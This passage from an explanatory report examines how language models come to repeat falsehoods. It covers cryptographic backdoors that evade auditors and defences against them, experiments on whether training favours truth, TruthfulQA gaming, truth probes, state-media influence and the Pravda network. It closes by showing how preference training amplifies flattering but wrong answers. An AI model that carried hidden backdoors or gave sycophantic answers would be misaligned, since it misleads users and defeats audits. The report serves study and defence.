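So a rarer trigger is easier to catch in this game. A function with one very rare exception is unusual in its class. The defender can repeatedly learn a more typical function from small samples of the original's outputs, which will probably miss the exception, and then check the suspicious input against the learned functions' majority vote. But the VC dimension of a network with billions of weights is enormous, so this guarantee is of little use for a chatbot.

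When computing power is limited, the defender can still win for any class of functions that is efficiently learnable. But the defender can't win for general computer programs of manageable size if programs can be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled program they construct. They also note that a defender who had the key used to build it could easily find the trigger.

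Sometimes a defender can succeed by looking at how a function reaches its answer. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of an input until it reaches an end point. Suppose that a clean tree and a backdoored one have 1,000 end points each and disagree on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, with all inputs equally likely. To single out so few inputs, the two trees must together ask at least 40 questions about the trigger, so one of them asks at least 20. The chance that a random input takes the clean tree that far is at most

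$$
\frac{1{,}000}{2^{20}}\approx 0.1\%
$$

The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and the defender only has to count the questions. Christiano and colleagues hope that similar defences exist for other kinds of model but have few examples.

The random choice of trigger favours the defender. A real attacker can choose the trigger, such as the hospital's form, and the paper acknowledges that this makes planting an undetectable backdoor too easy.

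### Defence without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes defences that make a backdoor fail without finding it. The paper compares them to handwashing: people wash their hands without checking for germs, because washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program *P* that should add two numbers, starting again from zero after reaching some limit, but is wrong on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add *x* and *y* safely, one picks a random number *u* and computes

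$$
C(x,y)=P\big(P(x,u),\,P(y,-u)\big)
$$

The random number cancels out, so the result is right if all three uses of *P* are right, which happens about 0.85³ = 61 percent of the time. Repeating this with 101 different random numbers and taking the most common answer cuts the chance of error to about 1 percent or less. A false answer planted for 17 + 25 would hardly matter, because the procedure almost never runs *P* on that sum.

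*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proves similar results for prediction tasks where the true answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula. For some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, the defender can produce a whole clean model. These methods only need to query the model and work even against backdoors that no efficient test can detect. The proofs rely on regularities in the true answers, which the attacker doesn't control. Facts about consumer products follow no such formula, and there is no known way to use a model's answers to random unrelated questions to work out whether a heater is safe.

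Another defence adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this makes the answer stable against changes much smaller than the noise, and that it reduces accuracy only slightly if the true answers change smoothly with the input. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* notes that an attacker can also corrupt every input near the chosen one. With text, the nearest equivalent to adding noise would be to reword the question, but a backdoor triggered by the question's subject would still activate.

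Retraining removed some backdoors in experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to remove every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The conversion adds enough redundancy that altering any single weight has no effect. A buyer who tried to teach the model something new would notice that it learned nothing. But most natural versions of the signature check also survive this kind of training.

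A client could instead require proof that the trainer ran an agreed program on agreed data, using random numbers the client supplied. This would block the tampering with random numbers, but producing the proof takes much more computing than the training. This approach is also harder to apply when the client is paying for the trainer's expertise and can't specify the program in advance.

### What the theorems mean for language models

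No audit that relies on queries alone can guarantee that every model from an untrusted source is clean, because a model might contain a signature check. This limit does not rule out scanners that find many ordinary backdoors.

The theory is less settled for auditors who have the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result that uses obfuscation to extend undetectable backdoors to a class of language models, even when the auditor has full access. The method is far from practical, and even the models in that class without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits, which would look strange in a normal chatbot. Kaneko also cites work that builds cryptographic circuits into the weights of transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, so that investigators can't elicit the hidden behaviour.

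None of these results shows that a chatbot trained in the usual way could carry a backdoor that no one with its weights could detect. They also don't show that a broad loyalty could be undetectable, since such a loyalty has to affect ordinary conversations without anyone supplying a key. Kaneko's theorem doesn't show that auditors will find either a backdoor or a broad loyalty, because learning a trigger rule from examples is a different task from noticing that a model has a backdoor.

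The theorems suggest that a developer should concentrate on protecting the model's weights and the random numbers used in training. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor requires more than poisoned labels, such as control of one of these. An insider might control both, but someone who only publishes poisoned web pages controls neither.

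## Does training make a model favour true answers?

Planted falsehoods would be less worrying if ordinary training counteracted them. In pretraining, a model only learns to predict text, and people disagree about whether this also leads it to favour true answers.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *AIs Want to Be Honest*, argues that training makes a model favour true answers. He says that every map, textbook and novel identifies London as the capital of England, so a model can use that fact to judge other claims. In his view, true statements support one another across subjects, while a false one contradicts something else. In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that geocentrism and racial pseudoscience were coherent systems too. Kelly also relies on Claude's remarks that correct answers feel more satisfying, but these are weak evidence because a model can produce them by imitating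 what people write.

The opposing view is that a model trained to predict text reproduces whatever its corpus contains. If nine in ten pages call the Veltrane heater safe, the model predicts best by answering "safe" nine times in ten. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely given the training text. A model should produce more of these as it gets better at prediction.

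Which view is right depends largely on whether the errors in the corpus follow a pattern that a model can learn.

### Truth as the shorter description

The principle of minimum description length gives Kelly's idea a precise form. It holds that the best model *M* of some data *D* is the one that makes the total description shortest:

$$
L(M)+L(D\mid M)
$$

The first term is the length of the rule, and the second is the length of everything the rule leaves unexplained.

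Suppose someone wants to write down the answers to 1,000 multiplication problems. If the answers are correct, "multiply the two numbers" covers them all. If each answer is wrong in one of 16 ways chosen at random, the description must also record which error occurred each time. That takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits per problem. But if every answer is exactly 7 too high, "multiply and add 7" is enough. The rule lengths in this table are invented for illustration:

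| Answers | Rule | Left to record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 bits | 0 | 50 bits |
| Always 7 too high | 60 bits | 0 | 60 bits |
| Error depends on the last digit of the first number | 100 bits | 0 | 100 bits |
| Error chosen at random | 100 bits | 4,000 bits | 4,100 bits |

Compression therefore favours the truth heavily over scattered errors but hardly at all over consistent ones.

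Prediction and compression are closely linked, because a model that gives an answer a probability of *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits. This length is the training loss in different units, so reducing the loss shortens the second term. The training loss doesn't directly include the first term, so the principle describes an ideal learner and can't be used to prove what a real network will learn.

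### An experiment with contradictory mathematics

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the idea by training models from scratch on mathematics. His main corpus contained 5,000 problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly, so correct and wrong solutions were equally common. In one version the errors were random, such as simplifying 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. In the other they were systematic. For example, the wrong solution to every problem of one type expanded *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*. The first models had 3.5 to 86 million parameters, and later ones, trained on related corpora, had up to 3.08 billion.

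The obvious way to score such a model is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. Krestnikov found that this test can show a preference where none exists. Suppose a problem has four equally likely errors. A model that only copies frequencies gives 0.5 to the truth and 0.125 to each error. The truth wins every pairwise comparison, with a share of

$$
\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.125}=0.8
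$$

but its share against all the errors together is

$$
\frac{0.5}{0.5+4\times 0.125}=0.5
$$

Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with every wrong one that his error generator could have produced. A score of 50 percent means no preference.

When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter models assigned the correct solution 59.0 percent of the probability on the first corpus and 59.4 percent on a second, in which each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution. The preference looked much stronger in the pairwise test, where the correct solution won 87.4 percent of comparisons on the first corpus.

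On the first corpus, the smaller models scored below 50 percent, and the smallest scored 18.6. A model can also score low because it is bad at the mathematics, so these scores don't show that the smaller models preferred errors. In a control with no false solutions, where a perfect score is 100, models with 3.5 million parameters averaged 64.1 and those with 86 million averaged 99.7. On the second corpus, models with 12 million parameters or more preferred the truth.

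The preference for correct solutions persisted even when random errors outnumbered them. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 20 percent of the time. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models gave it 36.1 percent of the time.

Models of all sizes showed no preference for correct solutions over false ones that followed the main systematic rules. On the first corpus, they favoured the correct solution in 43.5 to 48.8 percent of comparisons, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 percent to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The smallest models favoured the false rule in 72 percent of comparisons when it supplied 60 percent of the solutions, and in 90 percent when it supplied 80 percent. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false answer.

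The result was similar with real text. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, always making the same substitutions, and trained models on a mixture of true and altered paragraphs. The models gave the true version of a new paragraph the higher probability 45.9 to 48.7 percent of the time.

One experiment, which used a differently constructed corpus, was an exception. The 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct answer over a single systematic rule in 55.6 percent of cases, and the smaller models did so more often. Krestnikov leaves open which property of the rule made the difference, so his results don't establish that models never favour truth over a consistent falsehood.

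### When a model can predict the error

Krestnikov then varied how easily a model could predict which wrong answer would appear. Each false answer was the product plus a number chosen by a rule called the selector. An easy selector used one digit visible in the problem. A hard one used the sum of all the numbers in the problem, and none of the models learned it. The table gives the correct answer's share of the probability, where 50 to 51.3 percent means no preference.

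| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | 474 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By the hard selector | 54.8% | not run | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| By one false rule throughout | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By the easy selector | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The models favoured true answers only where they could not predict the error. This preference didn't grow steadily with model size, which gives no reason to expect that scale alone would produce a strong preference for truth.

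The scores for the easy selector could mean that the models leaned towards the false answers, or only that they were less sure of the correct ones. Krestnikov could not tell which, because he had deleted the models' weights. When he compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the selector had picked, the correct answer held about 65 percent at 474 million parameters. But this is again a pairwise comparison, and it leaves out the other wrong answers, which still got some probability because the models had only partly learned the selector.

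Krestnikov withdrew an earlier argument because of the same problem. In the first version of the paper, he had claimed that the preference for truth grows as the false alternative becomes more complex. When he increased the number of false rules from one to ten, the pairwise score rose by 32 points, but the true answer's share of the probability against all the errors combined fell from 47.9 to 38.7 percent. Adding rules had divided the same false probability among more answers. He now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they demonstrate.

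The paper is a single-author preprint, its models are small by commercial standards, and its clearest results come from formal mathematics. The results may also depend on the type of network. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters scored only 51.2 percent at favouring the truth over random errors, compared with 56.8 percent for a Qwen-style model of almost the same size.

Scattered errors can still do little harm to a model that has no preference for truth. Suppose 30 percent of a corpus gives the right answer and the other 70 percent is split evenly among seven wrong ones. The right answer is then the most common, so a model that always gives its most likely answer will be correct. This may partly explain why Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8 percent of problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5 percent after training with systematic ones. Advertisements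 for the Veltrane heater all make the same claim, and someone who plants a falsehood can make it just as consistent.

### Misconceptions that people share

Popular misconceptions are consistent errors too, and Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to test whether models repeat them. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a human participant. These scores counted "No comment" as a true answer. When answers also had to be informative, the model scored 21 percent and the human 87 percent.

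Larger models were generally less truthful. For the question of what happens if you smash a mirror, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 generated the answer that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest version's answer was seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues tested many questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, so its low score partly reflects how they chose the questions. However, larger models also did worse in other model families. On questions with the same form that did not involve misconceptions, larger models did better.

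The trend has since reversed. In January 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators, reported that the most capable models now usually score highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Even models without post-training seemed to improve with size, but they scored well below chat models of similar general ability. This suggests that post-training makes models much more truthful. The questions have been public since 2021, so some models may also have learned the answers.

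For more recent models, Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)* lists five results from May 2026, ranging from 73.41 for Qwen3-32B to 81.88 for Qwen3-235B. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) compares the same five models, so the figures probably come from the developers of one of the models. The list omits the leading commercial models, and its scores are hard to compare with those from 2021 because the formats differ.

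A high score on TruthfulQA may also reflect the wording of the answers. Alex Turner's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer. *Judging by the Cover*, a project published in September 2026, found that a classifier using six features of the wording, such as length and hedging, could still pick the true answer in this version 68.9 percent of the time without the question. The strongest clue was an opening negation, which appears in 25 percent of true answers and 6 percent of false ones.

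This might explain why backdoors that planted a negative tone tended to raise a model's TruthfulQA score in the ToxScreen project. A model that became more likely to write "No" would score higher without having learned any new facts. *Judging by the Cover* offers a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which the six features do little better than chance. Models rank in nearly the same order on the cleaned set as on the full set, so wording probably doesn't account for most of the differences between models.

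### Inferring who is writing

A corpus has many authors, and some are more reliable than others. A sentence about a broken mirror might be followed by a warning of bad luck in a book of folklore and by advice about gloves in a safety leaflet. To predict both texts well, a model has to infer what kind of author wrote each one.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group authors who share features into "personas". A model could then favour true statements when the text resembles the work of accurate authors, even on subjects it had not seen those authors write about. The paper reports supporting evidence from language models and from an artificial setup. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3's truthfulness changed significantly with the prompt, though its weights stayed the same. If the hypothesis is right, post-training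 may make a model more truthful partly by settling which kind of author it imitates.

JT-Safe-V2 uses a similar idea. Its developers fine-tuned it to associate a prefix in the system prompt, which asks for careful and safe answers, with high-quality responses. The prefix works much like a backdoor's trigger, but its purpose is benign and disclosed.

A model might also learn which sources deserve more weight when it takes in new information. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) studies this possibility. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit when nobody sets it as a goal. For example, if the regulator's notices repeatedly helped a model predict other texts and advertisements did not, later notices might change the model's answers more than later advertisements do.

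Both mechanisms depend on outward signs of reliability, which an attacker can copy. A model could favour the claims in a forged recall notice written in the regulator's usual style because genuine notices in that style had been reliable.

### Internal directions for true and false

If a model distinguishes accurate text from inaccurate text, the difference may show in its activations. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Such a probe follows a "truth direction", a pattern of activations along which true statements score higher than false ones. The probes also worked on sets of statements they had not been trained on. When the researchers altered the activations, a model treated false statements as true and true ones as false, which suggests that it uses this information.

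*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how ordinary prediction can produce such a direction. In its data, true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. Suppose half of all documents are entirely accurate and the rest entirely inaccurate. A model that recognises the kind of document from its first statement can predict whether the rest will be true. Otherwise it can only give each new statement even odds of being true, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. In the experiment, a very small network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false.

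This mechanism explains why a model might represent whether a statement is true, but not why it would favour true statements. After several false statements, the same representation would help the model predict another false one.

Recent tests show that some truth directions work well beyond their training data, while others measure something else. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that, on most sets of statements, wording could not explain Marks and Tegmark's results. Probes trained on statements about cities, including negated ones, were 96 and 99 percent accurate on negated statements about Spanish-English translation, while a classifier given only the wording scored 50 percent.

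Probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another failed on a seemingly easier task, judging statements that one number is smaller. Accuracy was 7 percent in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 55 percent in a 70-billion-parameter one, while guessing would give about 50 percent. The smaller model's probe had probably learned to detect whether the larger number came first, which identifies true statements in the first set but false ones in the second.

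How well a truth probe generalises also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and applied them to negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to zero, so the probes ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes in the middle layers worked well. Testing only on simple statements would not have revealed the problem, because the probes were nearly perfect on those from layer 4 onward.

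*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that such failures depend more on the language model than on the type of probe. The difference between the two Llama models on number comparisons is consistent with this, though it comes from only one pair of models.

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) describe earlier findings that probes and model outputs sometimes differ on whether a statement is true, and that the probes tend to be more accurate. Liu and colleagues question whether this difference proves that models "lie", as some researchers had concluded.

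These tests mostly use settled facts, where truth and common opinion agree. A direction that separates true from false statements about cities might therefore track what reliable texts usually claim rather than truth. To tell the two apart, researchers would need false statements that reliable texts repeat, and they could label those as false only if they had better evidence than the texts contain.

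### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning can reward an answer for being correct, regardless of how often it appears in the corpus. *JT-SAFE-V2* describes a typical arrangement in which one program checks mathematical answers by comparing formulas and another runs generated code in an isolated environment.

The method builds on an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model answer the same question several times and compares the rewards. In its basic form, answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the score

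$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}
$$

Suppose that two of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, including a systematic error like Krestnikov's, even if most of the corpus contained it. But if all eight answers were wrong, they would all score the same and the model would learn nothing from the question.

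Factual claims are harder to check with a program. JT-Safe-V2 checks them by comparing the answer with evidence retrieved from the training corpora and from "trusted websites". If the corpora are full of positive reviews of the Veltrane heater, this check could reward the false claim that the heater is safe. Whoever chooses the trusted websites also influences which claims are treated as true.

A program often can't look up or calculate the answer to a contested question. Economists disagree about how much a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and whether to raise it also depends on how one values higher pay against lost jobs. A developer can ask human raters or another model to judge the answers, but training then rewards whatever the judges approve of. *Truthful AI* warns that an AI system could make many different coherent statements, and that the selection criteria will determine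 which ones it makes. An AI that sells products, for instance, might choose the statements most likely to lead to a sale. The training method GRPO would work just as well with sales as the reward, and would then train a shop's assistant to give the answers that sell the most.

A program can check some parts of an answer to a contested question, such as whether a cited study exists, whether the answer quotes its figures correctly and whether the arithmetic is right. Training on these checks should reduce invented evidence, and habits such as looking for contradictions may carry over to the parts a program can't check. This training doesn't directly teach a model how much weight to give two sound studies that disagree.

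## What distortions do models inherit from their training data?

Krestnikov's models learned a consistent falsehood about as readily as the truth, and a government that controls its press can publish a consistent message in bulk. The resulting slant in a model is easier to notice than to trace to its source with proof. Suppose a user asks in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, and the assistant answers that it is a people's democracy. That answer may come from newspapers in the training data, from raters' preferences in post-training, or from the operator's system prompt.

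### Telling the sources apart

Researchers can try to separate these explanations by questioning a model before and after post-training. If the pretrained version already leans the same way, the lean more likely came from the training corpus. But most commercial developers keep the pretrained version private, and models trained only to predict text often answer questions incoherently. In 2024, David Rozado gave political questionnaires to 24 chat models, and most scored left of centre, while pretrained models scored near the centre. The difference suggests that post-training caused the lean, but Rozado considered the comparison inconclusive because the pretrained models' answers were so incoherent.

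Another way to look for these distortions is to ask one model the same question in several languages. The weights stay the same, so a difference in the answers suggests that the model relies on different text in each language. But developers tend to have less post-training data in smaller languages, which could also explain the difference.

If the corpus is public, researchers can search it for the suspected source of a distortion. Finding the text there doesn't prove that it changed the model's answers. To test that, they can add the text to another model's training data and see whether its answers change.

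The developer's nationality or intended audience is a poor guide to how a model responds to disinformation. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares four models that share a base model but received further training for different language communities. It reports that the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, and that the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that judging a model by its developer's nationality or intended audience can mislead.

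### State media in the corpus

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, combined several of these methods. They started with two collections of Chinese text, 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They looked for copies in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus made from web pages. For each document, they counted every sequence of five words, which gives a list of numbers *u*, and compared it with the list *v* for a state article:

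$$
\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}
$$

If two documents each contain 500 different sequences and share 100 of them, their score is 0.2, the lowest that counted as a match. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3.28 and 23.98 percent matched, depending on the keyword.

Waight and colleagues point out that this is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. The ratio was 12 when they also counted copies of Wikipedia text on other sites, which is a fairer comparison.

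Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still train on nearly nine in ten of the matches. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages by site in a different corpus and found that state media supplied 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages. The two projects used different lists of sources, but copying probably explains part of the gap.

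State media supply far more of the text in some smaller languages than in English, where their share never exceeded about 0.6 percent. They account for 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian ones, figures that include editorially independent broadcasters as well as outlets under state control.

Li and colleagues also found that state-controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. This sounds like a surge of propaganda, but state media as a whole shrank from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of English pages. Controlled outlets therefore supplied

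$$
0.39\times 0.36\%\approx 0.14\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.93\times 0.19\%\approx 0.18\%
$$

of all English pages in those years. The latest jump in their share came mainly from independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages.

### What the texts do to a model

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised state media. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The official wording was probably in their training data.

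To measure the effect, the researchers trained separate versions of Llama 2, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics, and ordinary web pages. Each version then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o judged whether each version's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a model without the extra documents. A result of 50 percent would mean no difference.

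After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets had a smaller effect in the same direction. The unscripted news covered similar events, so its weaker effect suggests that the scripting itself mattered. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy, while the one trained on ordinary web pages answered that it was an autocracy. Training on Chinese text also affected answers in other languages, most of all in Japanese and Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese.

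This result shows that state media can cause such a slant, but not how much of a commercial model's slant comes from them. The articles came near the end of Llama 2's training, and models tend to retain recent material better. A commercial model's training data would mix the articles with much more Chinese text from other sources.

To study commercial models, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On other questions, they did so 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, which makes it unlikely that models are simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

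The researchers then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourably the models described its government in that language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages or were slightly more critical in the national language. This pattern can't prove the cause, because countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, but it is what one would expect if the mechanism found in the Llama experiment also operated elsewhere.

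These tests show that what a model tells people about a government can depend on the language they ask in, even though the facts are the same. The tests did not measure accuracy, and a favourable answer isn't necessarily false.

### Differences between developers

Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked a range of models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They analysed whether each description implied a positive or negative moral judgement. The judgements differed between models from different regions, and when the same model answered in different languages. American models differed from one another over progressive values, while Chinese models divided by whether they were aimed at users abroad or at home.

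The comparison doesn't fully support the paper's title. A difference between two companies' models could come from their choice of web pages, their raters or their instructions, and may be unintended. The difference between languages within one model is better evidence that the training data matters.

Waight and colleagues found a clearer case of a developer's influence. DeepSeek's R1 gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o did on 99 percent of their prompts. DeepSeek and OpenAI can collect the same public web pages, so those pages alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. DeepSeek also has to comply with Chinese censorship rules.

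### Measuring political leaning

Many researchers have measured models' political leanings with questionnaires that require them to agree or disagree with statements. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that the answers changed with the method used to force a choice, with small changes in wording, and again when models could answer freely. Since users seldom ask chatbots to pick one of four options, a questionnaire score may be a poor guide to the answers people receive.

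Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall avoided this problem in 2025 by having more than 10,000 Americans judge open-ended answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 questions, both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, though an answer can seem slanted without being wrong. Models seemed less slanted when the researchers told them to be neutral.

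In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as essays defending and attacking the same policy. The score is the share of pairs in which the model helped both sides equally well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic used one of its own models as the judge. The test also rewards equal treatment even when one side has much better evidence.

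Training for truth can also produce a political lean. Suyash Fulay and colleagues reported in 2024 that reward models trained to prefer true statements rated left-leaning opinions more highly than right-leaning ones, and that the effect was greater in larger models. It was strong on climate and labour unions but weak on taxes. The researchers had tried to remove political content from the training data, but some may have remained, or the models may have associated left-leaning opinions with the style of factual writing.

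### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in many languages. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the network produced 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots instead of human readers. Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time.

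An academic reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots by repeatedly asking 13 questions from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Almost all the citations were in answers to questions about obscure details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The reply therefore attributes these citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. It also criticizes NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of questions and for mixing answers that endorsed a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

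The two explanations are compatible. Someone who invents an event and writes a thousand articles about it creates a data void, because no reliable outlet has reported on something that didn't happen. Such a campaign should work best on obscure subjects, so finding the citations on those subjects is weak evidence against a campaign. The academic sample is also smaller than it looks, since all 416 answers came from the same 13 questions.

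Later tests used different questions and got very different rates. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* covers NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, describes a 2026 test in which the British think tank Demos used stories from a sanctioned Russian organisation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects without mainstream coverage.

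| Test | Chatbots or models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | 33% repeated a false claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 | 5% supported a false claim |
| NewsGuard, in The Decoder, August 2025 | 10 | 35% repeated a false claim |
| Demos, in Lasi.lv, July 2026 | 5 | 16.6% used the material in a way that could spread it |
| NPR, August 2026 | Several popular chatbots | About 75% debunked the claim |
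| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | 70% and 71% repeated a contested or false claim |

The last row includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 percent of all its answers. For Mistral Large, the figures were 48 percent and about 34 percent. The rates in the table can't show whether chatbots improved over time, because the questions and the definitions of failure changed.

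### Training on a page or retrieving it

A chatbot can repeat a false claim from a web page because the page was in its training data or because its search tool has just found it. A citation is evidence that the chatbot retrieved the page, not that it was trained on it. In NewsGuard's audits, chatbots refused to answer 31 percent of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained web search. The Decoder reports that the share of false answers roughly doubled over the same period.

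Errors from retrieved sources can also change within minutes. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim found only in sources aligned with the Russian state. Some answers confirmed the claim outright, while others reported no evidence for it. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

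Blocking the sources of false claims may not be enough to stop a model from agreeing with them. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew those sites in their search results fell from 30 to 1 out of 34, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed. Other pages may have carried the same claims. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from blocking.

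*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions out of its training data. If Russian propaganda spreads the way Chinese scripted news does, many copies will remain on sites they did not filter out.

Nobody has shown publicly how much the network has changed any commercial model's weights. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*, a Czech news report, cites the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can be enough to get information into a model. But those documents taught models to write gibberish after a rare phrase, and no other text contradicted that pattern. Training data contains much less to contradict a false claim about an invented event than one about a well-reported battle, which thousands of articles describe accurately.

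### Rewarding agreeable answers

Preference training adds a distortion that need not come from the corpus. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will choose. If they choose answer *A* over answer *B* in a share *P* of comparisons, the standard method gives the two answers rewards that differ by

$$
r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}
$$

Reinforcement learning on these rewards includes a penalty β for moving away from the original model. If π₀ is the probability of an answer before this training and π the probability after it has fully converged, then

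$$
\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}
$$

Suppose answer *A* is flattering but wrong, answer *B* is correct, and raters choose *A* 60 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the model giving *A* by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the model gave *A* 10 percent of the time before training, it would give it about 87 percent of the time afterward. Real training doesn't fully reach this theoretical result, but a slight preference among raters can still produce a strong tendency in the model.

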